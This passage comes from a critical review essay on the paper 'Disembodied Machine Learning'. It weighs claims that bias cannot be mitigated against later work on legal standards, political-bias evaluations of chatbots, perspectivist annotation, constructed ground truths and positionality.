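The claims about choices are sound, and the formula above illustrates them well. The problem is that the paper then equates positions with biases. Its discussion section uses the phrase "subjective choices or biases" as if the two were the same, and the conclusion depends on that assumption.

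People use "bias" to mean at least three things. To a statistician, it means systematic error, as when a sample contains too many tweets from one user. It can also mean a social harm, as when a filter removes someone's harmless post because of its dialect. In the paper's broadest sense, it means having any perspective at all. Nobody can remove bias in this last sense, but that doesn't mean nobody can reduce a particular error or harm. Every flat map of the world distorts something, but a mapmaker can still correct a town that is on the wrong side of a river. After Karvonen and Marks's intervention, their models still reflected a perspective on what makes a good employee, but they had mostly stopped treating otherwise identical candidates differently by race and gender.

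Some of this confusion comes from the paper's field. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that researchers used the word for a wide range of behaviours that may harm different people for different reasons. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and 32% had no apparent ethical motivation. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Blodgett and colleagues agree with Waseem and colleagues that calling a system biased is a value judgement. They conclude that researchers should state which behaviours are harmful, to whom and why, which would make each claim of bias easier to test. People who criticise bias research sometimes also write its formulas. Hanna Wallach, for example, co-wrote both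 this survey and the paper by Agarwal and colleagues.

Perhaps by "mitigating" Waseem and colleagues mean removing bias altogether. That reading fits the abstract's last sentence, which says that debiasing methods "only correct for a fraction of biases". This claim is much weaker and almost certainly true. But correcting a fraction of biases is mitigation in the ordinary sense, so the weaker claim contradicts the claim that mitigation is "near-impossible". The word "fraction" also suggests a total, but Waseem and colleagues deny that bias is a finite quantity.

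Waseem and coauthors have a better argument, which does not depend on bias being impossible to remove. They warn that pursuing "bias-free" systems can hurt marginalised people by making a dominant group's standards appear neutral. They offer no evidence for this empirical claim, but the hiring study provides some for the related danger of false reassurance, since an employer who ran only the simple test would have believed the screening was fair. In the doctoral thesis *Oh, the humanity!* (2025), Ungless similarly objects to researchers who treat social bias as a "mathematical kink" to iron out. Drawing on case studies of sentiment analysis, image generation and TikTok, Ungless argues that such fixes often do more harm than good and that researchers should study real harms in particular settings. A developer could follow that advice and check whether it worked.

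### Measuring against a stated standard

People who defend measurement can accept that neutrality does not exist if they name the standard they are measuring against, and the law is an obvious one. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Jon Kleinberg, Cass Sunstein and colleagues grant that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination. But they argue that an algorithm requires its makers to be far more specific than a human decision-maker usually is, which lets investigators examine its decisions in ways they could not examine a person's. They think that with the right changes to law and regulation, algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect and so to prevent.

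Kim and Eisler develop the legal side in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026). Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group without justification can be unlawful regardless of intent. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a class action against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers had made separate judgements, with no common practice to challenge. But in 2025 a federal court called Workday's AI recommendation system for job applicants a "unified policy" and gave a nationwide case preliminary approval to proceed. A lawyer can also change one detail of a résumé and rerun the program to see whether the result changes. Kim and Eisler think the main obstacle to these claims is that the people affected rarely have the data.

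Waseem and colleagues could reply that choosing the standard is itself taking a position. Kim and Eisler's own essay includes a good example, a June 2026 Justice Department memo in which the Trump administration indicated that it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), shows how much can depend on the choice. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people 13 to 14 percentage points more often than white people. The gap was 3 to 4 points when Jung and colleagues adjusted for everything the officers had recorded, and about 15 points when they compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

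But the researchers can explain why they prefer the last figure. The smallest one adjusts for details such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race and are poor predictors of weapons, so it hides part of the legally relevant disparity. Someone who preferred the smaller figure could try to show that furtive movements do predict weapons, and the records would help to settle the question. The researchers' measure still can't be used to judge whether the stops themselves were fair, because it includes only people the police had already stopped. Critics can identify this limitation because the researchers stated their standard, which is roughly the accountability that Haraway wanted.

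Political bias is harder, because the law sets no comparable standard for chatbots. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. It took the standard from its own published rules for how its models should behave, and even the ideal answers it wrote to illustrate that standard did not score zero for bias.

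Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used a different standard. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic wrote that nobody agrees on a definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Models score well on its test by treating the two sides equally, but someone has to decide which views count as sides and whether they deserve equal treatment. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that a presidential order requires federal contractors' chatbots to be free of political bias, but defines this partly by the government's own position on contested issues such as diversity programmes.

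So the reply is correct, but it does not show that measurement is pointless. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) starts from a premise much like Waseem and colleagues' and argues that developers can still usefully approximate neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their standards, so a critic can reject a standard, or accept it and check the results. Waseem and colleagues' objection applies better to the word "objective", which makes a company's choice of standard sound like a fact about the world. OpenAI uses the word for the behaviour it wants, and Anthropic uses it in some of its training instructions.

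### Reflection as the remedy

Waseem and colleagues propose that the field "let go of fairness as a matter of bias elimination". They want designers to recognise their own position, consider whom their models favour or penalise, and reflect on "the subjective experiences that are given voice". This could improve the choices that Agarwal and colleagues leave to the user. For example, a team that asked who had labelled its data might find that almost all the gold labels came from outsiders, which it could not learn by adjusting ε.

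However, the paper gives no procedure for the reflection, no stage at which it should happen, and no way to tell whether a team has done it well. Data statements and model cards would be a natural place to record the results, but Waseem and colleagues mention them only as earlier work. Blodgett and colleagues are more specific and ask researchers to write down the harm and work with the communities affected.

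The paper also gives no rule for choosing between positions that conflict. Suppose a stricter abuse filter would remove more of the threats that women receive, but also more harmless posts in African American English. Both groups have a claim to be heard, and some people belong to both. A team could reflect on everyone's experience and still not know where to set the filter. Waseem and colleagues write that the choice of which positions get space in a model "remains a political question", but they do not say whether developers, users or legislators should make it.

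## Reception and later research

Waseem and colleagues do not appear to have published *Disembodied Machine Learning* in a journal or at a conference. Nearly six years later, arXiv still lists only the first version, with no journal reference. An anonymised copy on OpenReview, which many machine learning conferences use for peer review, suggests that the authors also submitted it to a venue there. A search for the title turns up no published version or rebuttal, although a critic could have responded without naming the paper in a title.

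### Work close to the paper

Talat's (2021) doctoral thesis on detecting online abuse, *It ain't all good*, overlaps with the paper. Talat argues that automated moderation centres on the experiences of some people to the detriment of others, who are often already marginalised. The thesis ends with a critique of the machine learning pipeline, but unlike the paper it also reports experiments. In some, Talat trained models to detect abuse alongside related tasks such as sarcasm detection, which improved the results. The paper suggests using the same technique to predict an author's attributes, whereas Talat used it in the thesis to capture what a speaker intends, which is arguably more useful for telling a threat from a joke.

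At least one later study, Lim and Pérez-Ortiz's *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), drew on the paper. It includes the paper in its bibliography, and two neighbouring passages of its discussion follow the paper's wording closely, one on bias as a finite resource and the other on disembodied designers, data and models. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz credit Haraway for the ideas in both passages and do not name Waseem and colleagues there. The 1988 Haraway essay they cite contains no such account of machine learning.

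In their own experiments, they used ChatGPT to ask GPT-4 to attach the name Rebecca or John to each of fourteen words. In nine of ten trials, it gave all seven family words to Rebecca and all seven career words to John. They also had it write profiles of the couple and choose who should lead workshops on the home and on management. It frequently chose Rebecca for the home workshop and John for the management one, even when nothing in the profiles supported that choice. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

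Lim and Pérez-Ortiz agree with "Disembodied Machine Learning" that bias cannot be isolated and optimised away, yet in their appendix they score techniques on how well each directly reduces it. They give adversarial training and more diverse data 8 each, and outside audits 5. They evidently found the paper's argument compatible with measuring bias and trying to reduce it.

Other researchers drew on Haraway independently. In 2020, Lucy Havens and colleagues used her work to develop a method of NLP research in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, and Jill Walker Rettberg used Haraway's essay to examine how mobile apps display personal data. Waseem and colleagues cite Rettberg but not Havens. Because several researchers were using the same essay, a later paper that resembles *Disembodied Machine Learning* was not necessarily influenced by it.

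### Keeping the annotators' disagreements

The paper's criticism of gold labels has developed furthest in perspectivism, which treats differences between annotators as information. Researchers keep each person's labels, and sometimes details about the person, instead of merging the labels into one. They may then train a model to predict each annotator's answer or the share of annotators who would choose each label. Fleisig, Blodgett, Talat and a fourth author review this work in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024).

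Fleisig and colleagues also point out that reducing statistical bias can increase social bias. When researchers treat the average label as the truth, an annotator far from it counts as statistically biased. But that annotator may belong to the same community as the person who wrote the post and understand it better than the other annotators do, in which case the average is the socially biased answer. Removing outliers to improve quality could therefore remove the best-informed annotators.

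Annotators' answers depend on the question they are asked as well as on who they are. In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. The second group was less likely to find a violation than the first was to find a match. Annotators seem to consider what will happen to the person they are judging. Descriptive labels may therefore be too harsh for a system that imposes punishments, whoever supplied them.

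Demographics explain less of the disagreement than the paper's discussion of white and black bodies might suggest. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement well. Another study found no significant gender differences across several tasks. In earlier work, Fleisig found that race mattered for hate speech but gender and education did not, while people's use of social media and their views on whether toxic content is a problem were very helpful for prediction. Other causes are more specific. For example, Venezuelan workers who labelled images made apparent errors because a Spanish word covered a slightly different set of objects from its English translation.

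These findings weaken the 2021 paper's suggestion that a model should learn to predict an author's demographic attributes along with its labels. The studies concern annotators, and authors may differ, but if knowing someone's gender does little to predict how they read a post, guessing an author's gender from the text is unlikely to reveal much about what they meant. Race may be more informative, but a guess about it would still be a proxy for things like the author's community and relationship to the reader, which a platform could sometimes observe directly.

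Perspectivists have also struggled to stop using the majority vote. Fleisig and colleagues report that most perspectivist papers still test their models against averaged gold labels. They think this is because a model usually has to give one answer, and researchers have few ways to judge a single answer except by comparing it with a single label.

One alternative they mention is to compare the whole spread of labels. Suppose that eight of ten annotators call a post abusive and two call it harmless, as in the earlier majority-vote example. One model puts the probability of abuse at 99% and another at 80%. Both agree with the majority, so an ordinary test counts both as correct. A measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the annotators' shares, *p*, with the model's probabilities, *q*:

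$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows when a model gives little probability to a label that people chose. The second model scores 0, and the first scores 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43, mostly because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the label the two dissenters chose.

Keeping every label is an improvement because it preserves the minority's view, but it doesn't show how large the minority should have been. It also rewards a model for copying the panel of annotators, so the score still depends on whom the project hired.

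Fleisig and colleagues offer some guidance on whose views should count. They describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where everyone's view has equal weight, to "expert-driven" labelling, where only some people's views are sought. A medical task belongs near the expert end and a community's own rules near the democratic end. They count lived experience as a form of expertise, which would favour insiders' views on reclaimed slurs. They want researchers to choose a point on this range openly, so that others can contest it. This is more guidance than the 2021 paper provides, though it leaves hard cases to judgement. Asking members of a small community to label abuse aimed at them also burdens them, and they may get little in return.

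### Whether every ground truth is constructed

Slurs suit the argument of Waseem and colleagues because reasonable people disagree about what counts as abuse. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) make a similar argument about all data, including measurements of other planets. They argue that every ground truth is a human construction and that researchers should state which choices went into it.

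The best example from Högberg and colleagues concerns the surface of Mars. Researchers trained a model to sort the terrain into 14 types, and it was right 74% of the time. They then relabeled the same pixels using five coarser types and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is the right ground truth until someone knows what it is for. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which kinds of terrain they must tell apart.

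Some of that improvement comes from having fewer labels. Once two kinds of terrain share a label, confusing them no longer counts as an error, and random guessing among equally common types would be right 20% of the time with five types but only 7% with 14. The higher figure therefore does not mean that the second model distinguishes Martian terrain better, and someone who saw only the two percentages could easily choose the less useful model.

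Other cases show what happens when people forget such choices. The makers of a well-known dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms labeled species of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which ones they were. That labeling is sensible for foraging, but it makes the dataset a poor basis for studying what makes mushrooms poisonous. In medical imaging, the makers of some public MRI datasets had processed the scans in undocumented ways that made the task easier. A model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

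Responding to objections, Högberg and colleagues argue that datasets don't simply represent natural facts, because different choices would have produced a different dataset. They also reject treating experts as oracles or neutral sensors, since medical experts disagree with each other and even with their own earlier assessments. They accept that more data might help a model work in more settings, but say that no amount would remove the choices. They concede that documenting everything takes work, but consider that work necessary.

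The first reply doesn't fully meet the objection. It shows that people choose the categories, but a label can still be right or wrong once they have chosen. Nobody had to distinguish sand from bedrock, but a rover that drives onto sand labelled as bedrock may get stuck whatever its designers believed. The paper's full title says that a ground truth is "not an Objective Truth", but the Mars case supports only the narrower claim that people choose what to label. With the reclaimed slur, people disagree about both the categories and the correct label. Waseem and colleagues' argument is strongest for cases like that, and they weaken it by treating all labels alike.

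Högberg and colleagues give more useful advice on what to do next. They ask researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and report how the results change. A team working on abuse detection could train one model on insiders' labels and another on outsiders', then publish both sets of results. This would be a concrete form of the reflection that Waseem and colleagues recommend, and one that others could check.

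### From everywhere or from somewhere

Neither perspectivists nor Högberg and colleagues expect to escape particular positions. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, thinks language models may offer a partial way out. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the resulting society. Critics have long doubted that people can forget who they are. Neuman suggests that a language model avoids this problem because it has no class, race or gender of its own but has learned from the writing of people with many identities. He calls this the "view from everywhere".

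Neuman proposes to test the idea by giving a model the same dilemma under different conditions. The model might be given no identity, be told it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker, or not be told which position it will occupy. An impartial model should make much the same choice whichever identity it has. Neuman would also replace familiar groups with invented ones called Orins, Belans and Taves, described only by details such as their numbers, incomes and health. If the model's choice changed when the real names were restored, the names would be influencing its choice. He would also make a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model protects whichever group is worst off in the scenario.

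He distinguishes two kinds of impartiality that are easy to confuse. Suppose one policy gives nine people 10 units of income and a tenth person 1, while another gives all ten people 8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten would expect 9.1 units from the first and 8 from the second, and might well choose the first. Rawls gives priority to the worst off and would choose the second. A model could follow either rule consistently, so its consistency would not show which rule is just.

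In the abstract, Neuman promises data comparing people, base models and finished models, but the paper contains no results from these comparisons, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis.

The phrase recalls Haraway's complaint about claiming to be "everywhere equally", though Neuman does not cite her and the complaint only partly applies to him. Haraway was criticising relativists, who decline to prefer any position, whereas Neuman wants a model to reach a judgement and defend it under changed conditions. He also denies that the positions in a model are equal. He writes that training data are not "twenty trillion equally weighted votes", because wealthy and literate people produce more text and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. He adds that any attempt to rebalance the data is a political choice with no neutral answer, a view close to that of Waseem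 and colleagues.

Haraway was also concerned with accountability, and Neuman has a reasonable answer to that too. He wants models only to advise. The people affected must be able to correct how a model represents them, and a government that asked a model what a community thinks, instead of asking the community, would be practising "technocratic ventriloquism". But these safeguards rely on people and institutions to do most of what the view from everywhere was supposed to do.

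A model could also pass Neuman's main test while reflecting a very particular position. If it applied the outlook of educated English-speaking professionals to every case, it could give the same answer whichever identity it had. Neuman lists this outlook as one possible source of a model's apparent fairness, and proposes comparing models before and after their later training to find out where it came from. That comparison might identify the source, but someone would still have to decide whether the outlook was a good one.

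Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply to Neuman that a model's text always comes from a particular position. Even if human writing as a whole contained every point of view, a company selects some of it, particular workers rate the model's answers, and another company may add its own instructions. They call the result "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". They also argue that "bias" is the wrong word for most of what language models do, because poems and conversations have no standard like the one the law can set for hiring decisions. They prefer to ask about positionality, meaning the position a model's text comes from and who answers for it.

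Waseem and colleagues had proposed much the same change in 2021, writing that they wanted to move the discussion from eliminating bias "towards subjective positionality". Murray-Rust and colleagues do not cite them among their more than 200 references. Both papers draw on Haraway, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

The 2026 version is better organised and clearer than the 2021 paper, which uses "embodiment" in shifting ways. At each stage, from collecting text to the final conversation, Murray-Rust and colleagues separate the position of the people doing the work, the behaviour they intend and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. A statement of the makers' values would have revealed their intention but not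 this result.

Murray-Rust and colleagues also note that some groups are asked to disclose their position more than others. Researchers have studied the backgrounds of annotators and users, who have little power over the finished system, while the companies that sell it tend to offer general claims about their values. Waseem and colleagues began with designers, but later research has produced far more information about annotators.

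Murray-Rust and colleagues consider whether they are taking positionality, an idea developed by and for marginalised people, and applying it to corporate products. They answer that the idea can also expose speakers who receive too much credit, as they think language models do. They accept that a model is not a person and cannot answer for what it produces. They use positionality only to describe the model, and hold the people and organisations around it responsible. That is sensible, but with so many involved, each can blame another. A model's position may also be hard to determine. In one study they cite, the framing of the prompt explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire.

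Their case against "bias" goes too far in one respect. They say that ordinary use of a language model offers no alternative output to compare, but researchers can often make one, as they did in the résumé tests. The AI companies' tests of political bias also show that a standard can exist outside hiring and lending, even if people dispute it. Even in the C4 example, someone had to compare how much African American English the filter removed with how much it removed of other kinds of English to show that it treated them differently, which is how researchers ordinarily measure bias.
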